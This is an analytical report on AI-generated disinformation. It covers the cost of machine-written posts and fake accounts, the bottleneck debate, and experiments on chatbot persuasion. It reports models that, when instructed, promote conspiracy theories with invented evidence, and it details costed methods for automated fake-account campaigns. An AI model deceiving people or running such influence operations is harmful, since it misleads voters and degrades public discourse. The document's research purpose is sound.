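The price of machine text has fallen sharply. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (2024) compares ways of producing ten news articles a day for a month. Xiezuobang, a Chinese content service, charges $15 an article, so the month's articles would cost $4,500. Google's Gemini could write them for $0.30, or a tenth of a cent each, and a rented machine running the open model Llama 3 could write them for $9. A 40-token post is roughly a twentieth as long as an article, so it would cost about $0.00005 with Gemini, one two-hundredth of the one cent in the example above.

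Cheaper writing changes surprisingly little in Musser's formula, as long as someone still reads the drafts. The table still assumes that the writer costs $0.44 and that the reviewer works five times as fast.

| Arrangement | Cost per usable post | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes | $0.44 | None |
| Model at one cent a draft, half usable, all reviewed | $0.196 | 55% |
| Model free, half usable, all reviewed | $0.176 | 60% |
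| Model free, all usable, all reviewed | $0.088 | 80% |
| Model at 2024 prices, half usable, no review | $0.0001 | Over 99.9% |

Making the model free adds five percentage points to the saving, and making every draft usable adds another twenty. Dropping the reviewer cuts the remaining cost by a factor of nearly a thousand.

An operator can now do this with ordinary commercial tools. Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026), in *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, tested platform defences for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Latvia. They kept prompts in a spreadsheet. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the posts, other tools made images and videos, and a commercial service published everything through fake accounts. After the initial set-up, the system ran without human help. The posts were deliberately non-political, so the test does not show that the system can keep a political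 campaign on message.

A campaign that posts without a reviewer risks exposing its accounts. In 2023, networks of Twitter accounts gave themselves away by posting ChatGPT's standard refusal to carry out a request. Musser points out that a campaign that only wants to distract people can tolerate such mistakes, because no single post matters much. A more careful operator could check one draft in ten, which brings the labour cost in the "all usable" case down to less than a cent a post.

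The saving is also large for conversations. One post can reach thousands of readers, but a person arguing with a stranger online is writing for one. *Tailored Truths* (2025), a study of debates between people and language models, puts the length of a debate at 15 minutes. One of its benchmarks for human labour is the $2.13 an hour that trafficking victims in Myanmar reportedly receive for running romance and investment scams. At that rate, a debate costs 53 cents in labour. The study's "mixed" model set-up is 119 times more cost-effective, which works out at less than half a cent per debate. No troll farm could afford to give every reader 15 minutes of a writer's time, so models make individual debates possible on a scale that human labour did not allow.

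### From a post to a whole budget

These percentages apply only to writing. Musser warns that the model leaves out a campaign's other costs, and that an operation may spend more on maintaining fake accounts and finding channels for its posts than on writing them.

If writing takes up a share *s* of the budget and a model cuts its cost by a fraction *r*, the campaign saves *s* × *r* of its total budget. When writing is 20% of the budget, the 55% saving in the worked example cuts total spending by 11%, and even free writing would cut it by only 20%. If writing were free and the operator spent the savings on expanding every part of the campaign equally, the campaign would be 1/(1 − *s*) times as large. It would be 1.25 times as large if writing was 20% of the original budget, and five times as large if it was 80%.

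Few public figures show how much of a disinformation campaign's budget goes to writing. BuzzFeed News reported in 2014 that the Internet Research Agency had 600 employees and a budget of $10 million, half of it set aside for payments in cash. Musser takes the cash to be wages. If that is right, and if every employee only wrote, free text would have saved the agency half its budget. The true share was probably lower, since some staff must have done other work. Public contracts suggest that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations between January 2019 and November 2020, but that total doesn't separate writing from other costs.

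An organisation may also ignore a saving it could make. Musser suggests that a propaganda department whose standing depends on how many people it employs has no reason to replace them, and that managers who can't measure the effect of their posts are under little pressure to produce them more cheaply.

### What accounts and views cost

Market prices give another way to estimate the share. Most platforms require new users to enter a code sent to a phone number. Dealers with thousands of SIM cards sell these codes to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries.

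| Purchase | Price |
|---|---|
| Code for a US phone number, average across platforms | $0.26 |
| Code for a UK phone number | $0.10 |
| Code for a Japanese phone number | $4.93 |
| Code for X or Instagram, average across countries | $0.10 |
| Code for WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| 156,000 fake views on X | €10 |
| 17,442 fake comments on advertisements | €121 |
| 206,234 views of advertisements | €130 |

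The code prices come from the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025), and the last three rows come from the purchases by Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. Jon Roozenbeek, who helped lead the Cambridge study, told The Jerusalem Post that the costs are "absolutely trivial".

The list prices don't account for codes that fail or accounts that platforms remove. When the Cambridge team tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, one large dealer's codes worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. The NATO centre's testers found that platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts behind their purchases within five weeks, up from about 13% a year earlier. X had removed 82% and TikTok only 4%. But an operator who loses half of 1,000 accounts can buy codes for 500 new ones on X for about $50.

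These prices are still compatible with Musser's remark that accounts often cost more than content, because a code buys only an empty account. The operator then has to spend time and labour giving it a believable history and attracting followers, and that work is lost if the platform removes the account.

Most bought engagement doesn't directly add to the number of people who see a post either, because the fake views and comments in the table come from machines. They may still make the post look popular. Advertising does reach people, because the platform itself puts the post in their feeds. The €130 paid for advertisements run from purchased fake accounts, at about 63 euro cents per thousand views.

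So a few hundred views can cost less than writing the post. Forty-four euro cents, close to Musser's price for a hand-written post, would have bought about 700 of these views. Showing a post to 50 people this way costs three cents, so writing makes up more than 90% of the total cost. At 700 views the two costs are equal, at about 2,800 views writing falls to 20% of the total, and at 100,000 views it is less than 1%. Cheap text therefore saves a campaign a larger share of its costs when each post reaches few people than when one good story reaches a large audience.

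The calculation makes paid distribution look better than it is. The test was small and used harmless advertisements, whereas a platform may reject an advertisement for a conspiracy theory. Viewers also showed little interest, leaving 200 likes, or about one per thousand views.

### The bottleneck thesis

In *How to Prepare for the Deluge of Generative AI on Social Media*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) argue that getting misinformation into people's feeds costs far more than creating it, and that generative AI does not lower that cost. In a summary of the essay, *Is AI-generated disinformation a threat to democracy?*, they write that "the bottleneck has always been distributing disinformation, not generating it".

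Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is an AI-generated image from 2023 that appeared to show an explosion near the Pentagon. It was a poor fake in which the bars of a fence ran into each other, and the local fire department soon denied the story, but it caused a short panic and moved the stock market. They note that an old photograph of a bombing might have worked as well. The image spread because the account that posted it had a blue check mark, which made the account look like a news organisation, and because verified accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers reshared it.

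The example supports their claim that distribution mattered more than creation, but it doesn't show that distribution is expensive. They say themselves that verified status had become cheap and easy to get. Reach was the bottleneck because nobody could count on large accounts to reshare a verified account's posts. The advertising prices are consistent with this, since views are cheap but an operator can't buy real people's willingness to pass a post on.

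In a later restatement that both men worked on, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) reviewed the risks of openly released models and assessed Musser's paper. They found that it defined the threat clearly and stated its assumptions, but they saw no evidence that the extra content would meet any demand or work in the real world. They also judged that maintaining profiles and avoiding moderation would probably "overshadow" the cost of writing. That is a reasonable guess for a large operation, but they give no figures.

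Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that more misinformation leads to more consumption only if people want more than they can find, and they see no sign that people do. Making up a story was already cheap, and large numbers of false posts already go unnoticed. People who want misinformation are also easy to satisfy, because they care less about which story they get than about the broad narrative it supports.

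Their evidence is that demand for misinformation can differ widely even where supply is similar. Conspiracy theories are easy to find online all over the world, yet they are more popular in more corrupt countries. Within a country, a small group of strong partisans and people who distrust institutions consumes most of the misinformation, although everyone else could find it just as easily. Attention is also finite, so a new post mostly takes views from other posts.

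The argument is strongest for the general public, though Simon, Altay and Mercier concede that it rests mainly on evidence from rich democracies. It is weaker for the few heavy consumers, who already seek out this material and might want more. Even if millions of posts go unread, a particular community may still lack enough of the kind it likes. QAnon's main message board is better evidence on this point. It received 10,000 new posts a day, so it was not short of text.

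The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published Kapoor and Narayanan's essay, has since released *Don't Panic Yet*, a report on generative AI and elections. The report warns that alarmist talk about AI could itself reduce trust in democracy and satisfaction with it.

### What cheap writing can do besides save money

In some of the best replies to the bottleneck thesis, critics accept that reach is the limiting step but argue that cheap text improves it. For example, fake accounts may last longer if a model removes the copied text and language mistakes that give many of them away. Musser counts this as a quality improvement that the cost figures don't include.

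Keeping fake accounts running longer could be worth more than the money saved on writing. Suppose a fake account gains ten followers a day until the platform removes it. It averages 150 followers over its life if it lasts 30 days, and 300 if it lasts 60. An operator whose accounts survive twice as long therefore has twice the audience at any one time. By comparison, if writing is 20% of the budget, making it free lets the operator run a campaign a quarter larger.

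It is uncertain how much longer accounts would survive, because platforms also look at when accounts post and whom they interact with, which rewording doesn't hide. Models can also repeat themselves, and participants in the 2024 election study were less likely to take a model's text for human writing when its posts resembled one another. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues bought the same fake engagement for AI-generated and hand-made posts. Sellers delivered it faster to the AI-generated posts on X and Instagram, but faster to the hand-made ones on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte. This tests how platforms respond to fake engagement more than how they respond to the text, but it gives no sign of a general advantage for AI-generated posts.

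Cheap text can also help a campaign reach people who are already reading someone else's posts. An analysis by the company Cyabra in the same report describes fake accounts that leave relevant comments under posts by journalists and influencers. Each comment has to fit the post, so the operator can't reuse text, and the cost of writing limits how many posts an account can comment on. The cost of reach therefore depends partly on the cost of writing, although the bottleneck thesis treats the two as separate.

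Even Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI helps campaigns write fluently in foreign languages. Musser's figure of $0.44 per post is for a Russian writer, who may not sound American. If a writer who does costs $20 an hour and writes 15 posts an hour, each post costs $1.33, and a model that writes equally well saves three times as much as it would by replacing the Russian writer. But an operator who wants to check the drafts needs an expensive reviewer with the same command of the language, so again only campaigns that skip the review get the full saving. Musser also doubts that models can reliably imitate the habits of small communities, which would include a conspiracy forum with its own slang and sacred texts.

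The saving matters most to people who couldn't afford a campaign before. Someone who paid $4,500 a month for 300 articles and about $150 for advertising would now pay little more than the $150, a fall of about 97%. The Internet Research Agency could have saved at most half. The 2024 election study found that some models small enough for a home computer wrote about as convincingly as much larger ones, so anyone who owns a computer can produce text for almost nothing. Cheap writing may therefore do more to bring in new operators than to strengthen existing ones, although newcomers start without an audience.

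This argument fits conspiracy movements poorly because their members write for free. If the wage *w* is zero, the condition in Musser's model can never hold, because a machine can't be cheaper than an unpaid writer. A believer may still use a language model to save time or write better, but only outsiders who have to pay for text, such as a foreign agency or a website that earns money from visits, save money by using one.

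### Many attempts at one hit

The best case for quantity is the hope, mentioned earlier, that one post out of a great many goes viral. If each post has a chance *q* of success, it fails with probability 1 − *q*. If the posts succeed or fail independently, all *n* fail with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one hit is

**1 − (1 − *q*)^*n***

Suppose *q* is one in 100,000 and the operator has $440 for writing.

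| How the operator writes | Cost per post | Posts for $440 | Chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | $0.44 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Model with a reviewer | $0.20 | 2,200 | 2.2% |
| Model without a reviewer | $0.0001 | 4.4 million | Almost 100% |

The reviewed model barely changes the odds, while the unreviewed one makes an unlikely outcome almost certain. One viral post may also matter more than thousands that reach 50 people each. But the table holds *q* constant from the first post to the last.

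Because attention is finite, each post's chance of becoming a hit, *q*, falls as the number of posts grows. Suppose *q* is one in 100,000 at 1,000 posts and changes in proportion to the number of posts raised to the power −*a*, as viewers per post did in the earlier calculation. If *a* is 0.5, the 4.4 million posts have about a 48% chance of producing a hit. The chance is 2.3% if *a* is 0.9, hardly better than with a reviewer, and 1% if *a* is 1.

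The right value of *a* depends on where the posts go. Lohn and Musser's estimate for Twitter implies about 840 million posts a day, so 4.4 million spread over a month would make up less than 0.02% of the total and take almost no attention from anything else. On QAnon's main message board, the same number would exceed what its users wrote in a year. A campaign aimed at one conspiracy community would therefore use up its readers' attention with far fewer posts than a campaign aimed at a whole platform.

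A campaign on a large platform also needs accounts to post from. At one post an hour, publishing 4.4 million posts in a month takes about 6,100 accounts. Codes for that many accounts on X would cost about $610, more than the text itself, and none of the accounts would have followers. For such accounts, *q* can be split into the chance that a real person sees a post and the chance that the post takes off once seen. If only one post in a hundred is seen, *q* falls to one in ten million, and the chance that 4.4 million posts produce a hit drops from near certainty to 36%.

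The operator could buy advertising to give every post a first audience. At the prices in the NATO centre's test, 100 views cost 6.3 euro cents. If a euro is worth a dollar and the original *q* applies to posts that start with 100 viewers, $440 covers the writing and advertising for about 875 hand-written posts, with a 0.9% chance of success, or 7,000 machine-written ones, with a 6.7% chance. Machine writing still improves the chance nearly eightfold, but before advertising costs were included, it multiplied the number of posts by 4,400.

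On some platforms, newcomers can reach an audience without first building a following. Kapoor and Narayanan observe that on TikTok, where an algorithm chooses what people see, a video's reach depends on its content rather than on who made it, and that some synthetic videos have had tens of millions of views. This weakens their thesis for such platforms, although their examples are entertainment videos, not written conspiracy theories.

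The attempts are also less independent than the formula assumes. Thousands of posts from one prompt share a theme and a style, so if readers ignore the first hundred, they will probably ignore the rest. A platform that recognises the network can also remove all the posts at once. An established promoter has a much higher *q* because followers see each post, but posting thousands of times a day would probably drive those followers away.

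## Experiments on how far AI-written text changes minds

A campaign that can't reach more people can still gain influence by persuading more of those it reaches. Since 2021, researchers have measured this effect in experiments. They randomly assign participants to read a message, talk to a chatbot or do something unrelated, then compare how strongly each group agrees with a statement.

Some studies give the difference between the groups in points on a 0-to-100 scale, and others give the change in the share of people who agree. These measures aren't interchangeable, because an average can rise by five points without anyone changing sides.

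### Messages that people only read

*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early comparison of AI-generated text with real propaganda. The team took six articles that journalists or researchers had traced to covert campaigns, probably backed by Russia or Iran, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. The prompt stated the original article's main point in a sentence or two and included three propaganda articles on other subjects as examples of style. In December 2021, the team had 8,221 Americans each read articles on two of the topics and rate the main claims of the other four without reading about them.

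Among people who read no article, 24.4% agreed with claims such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US–Mexico border wall. Agreement was 47.4% among those who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's articles, so GPT-3's articles had about 83% of the effect and took very little human work. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended point, and without them the difference between the two kinds of article was no longer statistically significant.

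With better prompts and only the best article on each topic, agreement reached 52.7%, higher than for the real propaganda. That figure overstates GPT-3's persuasiveness, because the researchers picked the best articles using the respondents' own answers, which a propagandist wouldn't have in advance. Some of those articles probably scored highest by chance.

These effects are very large for political persuasion, partly because of the topics. Few Americans probably had a firm view on Saudi funding for the border wall, so one article could supply most of what they knew about it. The survey also asked for readers' opinions right after the article, and the paper reports no follow-up.

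The effects are much smaller on familiar issues. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 Americans in late 2022. Messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 shifted readers' views by about two to four points on a 101-point scale, as did messages from ordinary people. In the one experiment that asked who had written the messages, about 94% of those who read the AI's messages thought the author was human.

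OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report, compared articles and chatbots from GPT-4o with articles by professional writers. The AI versions were no more persuasive overall, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some British participants read a 200-word message from GPT-4o or GPT-4.5. These messages moved opinion by six to seven points.

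| Experiment | Outcome | AI text | Human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, six propaganda topics | Share who agree | +19.1 | +23.0 |
| Bai and colleagues, smoking ban | Points on scale | +3.6 | +3.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, assault weapons ban | Points on scale | +1.8 | +2.4 |
| Bai and colleagues, four other policies | Points on scale | +3.2 | Not tested |
| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4o | Points on scale | +6.1 | Not tested |
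| Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, GPT-4.5 | Points on scale | +6.9 | Not tested |

Newer models may write more persuasive messages, but the experiments differ too much in country, issue and comparison group to be sure. In the experiments that included human writers, AI text was about as persuasive as theirs. A propagandist who replaces human posts with AI posts should therefore expect roughly the same persuasive effect per view. Those experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so a current model might do better.

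### What makes a chatbot persuasive

The strongest evidence that persuasive AI text is a threat comes from conversations. Between December 2024 and May 2025, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models, each instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Those with GPT-4o moved opinion 41% further than a written message did, and those with GPT-4.5 moved it 52% further.

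A smaller body of work disagrees. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interaction nor tailoring a message to its reader clearly beat a generic AI message. On tailoring the two teams nearly agree, because knowing about the participant added less than half a point in the British study. Other changes added more:

| Change to the chatbot | Gain in points |
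|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's initial training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o as of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| For open models, a second model that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies | 2.3 |
| An instruction to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size, so the gain came from how OpenAI refined the model after initial training. Picking the best reply raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. An operator therefore doesn't need a leading company's model to run a persuasive chatbot.

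Most of these gains came with more checkable claims. Each extra claim in a conversation corresponded to about 0.3 points of persuasion. Accuracy tended to fall, though. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that a chatbot with every advantage would move opinion by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed, but that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

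The falsehoods don't seem to explain why the text was persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make facts up, it became slightly less accurate and no more persuasive. This evidence suggests that lying makes a disinformation campaign neither more nor less persuasive.

### Voters

Opinions about well-known politicians are harder to change. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of chatbots during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In 2024, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on the study, puts the average effect at two to three points on a 100-point scale, with about a third of it remaining a month later.

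The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on supporters. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points after about six minutes. *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes this as roughly four times the effect of an average political advertisement. A similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs produced shifts of more than ten points. Voters had probably thought less about that proposal than about Trump.

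Stated voting intentions also moved. In the United States, a pro-Harris conversation raised support for Harris by 2.1 percentage points, and a pro-Trump one raised support for Trump by 1.4. In Canada, the chatbot promoting the Conservative leader, Pierre Poilievre, raised support for him by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, but by only 2.5 when Lin and colleagues told it to avoid them. According to a summary by Nature Asia (2025), participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the results are harder to dismiss as the product of deception.

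### Models against expert persuaders

The most demanding comparison between AI and human persuaders is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), in which 6,923 people held 18,978 conversations with either a person or one of six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The human persuaders included the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, fundraisers who had each held around 10,000 conversations in their careers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. Top performers could win £1,000.

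| Human persuaders | Their effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching lasted about eight hours and let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still won, and none of the 275 people did better than its average. In a further experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised donations by 21 pence per person, while professional fundraisers raised them by just under 7 pence.

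The AI's lead depended on how much it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while debaters typed 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the models to human speed and length, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models tied with the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims persuaded about equally well, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

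So the advantage over experts itself comes from cheap, fast writing, which complicates the contrast between cheap AI text and persuasive AI text. This is also a reason to doubt that the advantage extends to posts. In the experiment, people had to compose every reply live and couldn't paste prepared text. Someone writing a post can spend an hour on it, and the post has to be short whoever writes it.

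Most of the effect wears off. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found 36% to 42% of it remaining after a month. In the expert study, 2,782 people answered again after five to ten months, and the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. The difference in donations had disappeared after four and a half months. A campaign just before an election could benefit from an effect that lasts a few weeks, but building a lasting movement would take repeated contact.

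### Conspiracy beliefs in both directions

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to theories that are still developing. An AI could presumably also increase belief in conspiracy theories, and *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans.

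People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 took part. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. In most versions of the experiment, it was allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
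| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o under orders to be truthful | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |

The newer models in the table moved belief further than GPT-4o in both directions, except for GPT-5.2. It usually argued against the theory even when instructed to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. Safeguards can therefore work, but those on the standard GPT-4o did little to stop it from promoting conspiracy theories. Commercial models also follow instructions to argue about ordinary politics. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), four leading models from 2025 complied in every conversation when told to persuade people about immigration or the minimum wage.

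A rule against false statements helped, but GPT-4o still raised belief by 4.6 points under that rule, because a model can choose true facts that suggest a false conclusion. A fact-checker who checks each claim separately would find little to correct in such text.

Arguments against the theories had one advantage, which was that they produced large shifts in belief more often. When GPT-4o without safeguards argued against a participant's theory, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% when it argued for the theory. A second conversation that rebutted the false claims left belief lower than it had been before the experiment. But ethics required that every participant who had heard the case for a theory receive this correction before leaving, so the study couldn't measure how long an uncorrected belief would have lasted.

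### From belief to sharing

The last of these experiments also measured sharing. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 1,272 participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and say how likely they were to publish it. They counted a post as shared if its author put the likelihood above 50 out of 100.

Conversations arguing against the theory cut the share of participants who would publish a post supporting it by 24 percentage points and raised the share who would publish one opposing it by 22. Conversations arguing in favour had much smaller effects. Claude increased support in posts by 8.8 points and Grok by 8.5, both just short of statistical significance, and Gemini had no clear effect. Belief rose by 16 to 23 points in the same conversations, so many people became more convinced of a theory without becoming willing to promote it.

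The researchers suggest that people are cautious about publishing something that may be false because it can damage their reputation. If so, a persuasive chatbot is a poor way to recruit people to spread a conspiracy theory. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), which covers other kinds of action, reports sizable effects on behaviours such as donating a bonus. But according to Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, the same work found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated.

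The sharing result may apply less well to a network such as QAnon, for two reasons. First, the participants were undecided people imagining a public post, whereas committed followers mostly address one another and may improve their standing in the group by sharing. Second, the experiment measured willingness to write an original post, while amplifiers mainly reshare other people's posts. The fake-news experiment described earlier is closer to resharing, and in it AI text was no more shareable than human text.

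### Why a feed is different

The participants in these studies were paid for their attention, while people scrolling through a feed may skip a post after a few words. Conversations require even more attention. Those in the expert study lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe people's willingness to sustain such discussions outside a survey as a "critical bottleneck".

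Distrust may also weaken the effect. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT, trying to correct misconceptions about economics, persuaded people less if they thought it was politically biased. Just knowing that an AI wrote something seems to matter little. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that called itself an AI did as well as one that claimed to be human.

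If a committed resharer's belief in QAnon is already 95 out of 100, it can rise by five points at most, so making text more persuasive adds little to its effect when it circulates only among believers. Persuasiveness matters more when undecided people encounter the claims. Consistent with this, the AI's lead over human persuaders fell from 8.7 points among people fairly opposed to its position to 3.7 among people fairly sympathetic to it.

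Written messages may have a different effect. Bai and colleagues found that people who already supported a policy supported it slightly more after reading an AI-written message in its favour. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that posts could strengthen the views of people who already lean towards a conspiracy theory. Even then, most of the additional effect would come from people who still have doubts, and the heaviest resharers probably have few.

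### The price of a changed mind

A persuasive message also has to find someone to persuade. Chen and colleagues estimated the combined cost of reaching and persuading American voters:

**cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of those people who are persuaded**

They began with two experiments on about 10,000 people. In the first, a chatbot based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a three-minute video by a teacher both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points, of which about 5 remained after five weeks. In the second, a newer Claude model was no more persuasive than real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds. Both chatbots used techniques from door-to-door canvassing, such as listening and building rapport. In the British study, a similar approach was less effective than simply telling the model to be persuasive, so these chatbots may have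 been less persuasive than they could have been.

To estimate the cost of reaching people, the team advertised a chatbot on Meta's platforms and got 55 conversations for $199.74. Including five cents for running the model, each conversation cost $3.68. With a lasting effect of 5 points, that came to $74 per persuaded voter. Offering people $1 to take part reduced the figure to $53, and recruiting them through the survey site Prolific reduced it to $48.

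Chen and colleagues priced video advertisements at $50 per thousand views, or five cents per view. They asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in a survey would survive in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest answer, 1%, which gives a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points and a cost of $100 per voter persuaded. On those assumptions, the chatbot is cheaper.

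But the comparison discounts the advertisement by 99% and does not discount the chatbot at all. The team acknowledges this choice, which determines the result. The rows marked with an asterisk apply the experts' median of 14% to the study's other figures.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Share persuaded | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisement, 1% of survey effect | $0.05 | 0.05% | $100 |
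| Advertisement, 14% of survey effect* | $0.05 | 0.7% | $7 |
| Chatbot found through Meta, full effect | $3.68 | 5% | $74 |
| Chatbot with $1 payment, full effect | $2.64 | 5% | $53 |
| Chatbot through Prolific, full effect | $2.39 | 5% | $48 |
| Chatbot found through Meta, 14% of survey effect* | $3.68 | 0.7% | $526 |

The $526 is probably too high, since someone who chooses to talk to a chatbot is likely to pay more attention than someone waiting for a video to end. But even at full effect, the chatbot costs about seven to ten times as much as an advertisement that keeps 14% of its effect. The chatbot is cheaper only if advertisements keep less than about 1.4% to 2.1% of their effect. A chatbot twice as persuasive would cost $24 to $37 per voter, still well above the advertisement's $7.

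Almost all of the chatbot's $3.68 cost comes from finding someone to talk to. The text accounts for only five cents, so a cheaper model would hardly change the total. Few people also respond to the invitation. Of 8,253 people who saw one on Meta, only 73 wrote at least two messages. At that rate, 5,000 people would produce 44 conversations and about two lasting changes of mind. Showing the same 5,000 people an advertisement would change two or three minds if 1% of the survey effect survived, and 35 if 14% did.

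The sharing experiment allows a similar estimate of the cost of recruiting people to spread a conspiracy theory. If Claude really raised willingness to post by 8.8 points, and the effect held outside the survey, conversations at $3.68 each would produce one more willing poster for every $42 spent. At the NATO centre's advertising prices, $42 would buy about 66,000 views, counting a euro as a dollar. Few ordinary accounts would bring a campaign that many views, though an account with a large following might.

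How many minds a text changes depends on the size of its audience as well as its effect on each reader, and audiences are rarely equal. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that exposure to online content varies far more than persuasiveness per exposure, and that quantity may therefore matter more than quality. In the experiments, a good persuader is two or three times as effective as a poor one, while one post can easily have a thousand times as many viewers as another.

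### When people start the conversation themselves

This reasoning assumes that a campaign has to find its own audience. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. If a person opens the conversation, the only cost is the five cents for running the model, because no advertisement is needed. At 5 points of lasting effect, each persuaded voter costs $1, less than the $7 for the advertisement. This is the best reply to the argument about cost, and it gets stronger as chatbot use grows.

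Frequent use might also offset the fading of each conversation's effect. Suppose a conversation moves someone by 10 points, 40% of the effect remains a month later, and the person has one such conversation every month. If each adds another 10 points, the total just after a conversation approaches

**10 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 16.7 points**

No experiment covered here has tested whether the effects of repeated conversations add up in this way. Each conversation might have less effect than the last, as people hear the same arguments again. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade, although people who trusted AI were easier.

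However, only the company that runs a chatbot can reach its users this cheaply. An outside campaign can't tell ChatGPT what to argue in other people's conversations. It would have to build a chatbot that people want to use, get its stories into the material that popular chatbots draw on, or send text messages and have a model handle the replies. Political campaigns already send texts by the billion. Texting would avoid the cost of advertising, but the campaign would still need phone numbers and willing recipients.

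The company itself faces none of these obstacles. The experiments suggest that if it told its model to promote a conspiracy theory, many undecided users would believe the theory more. They also suggest that if the model argued against the theory, as GPT-5.2 did even when instructed otherwise, the same users would believe it less and be less willing to post in support of it. People who ask a chatbot whether aircraft trails contain mind-altering chemicals are often undecided, much like the participants in these experiments, and the answer they get depends on the model's training and instructions.

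## What AI has changed in documented influence operations

Propagandists have now had several years to try AI text on real audiences, and their use of it can be compared with a forecast from just before they began. Goldstein and colleagues published the forecast in January 2023, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and drew on a 2021 workshop with 30 experts. They expected seven changes in who runs influence operations, how those operators behave and what they publish.

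| Area | Expected change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | More propagandists, of more kinds | Cheap text makes campaigns attractive to more people |
| Actors | Hired firms matter more | Firms that automate their writing gain an advantage |
| Behaviour | Larger campaigns | Automated writing is easy to scale up |
| Behaviour | Existing tactics become more efficient | Expensive methods, such as testing messages across platforms, get cheaper |
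| Behaviour | New tactics | Models can hold personal conversations in real time |
| Content | More credible and persuasive messages | Models make up for a writer's poor grasp of a language or culture |
| Content | Propaganda is harder to discover | Operators no longer need to paste the same text everywhere |

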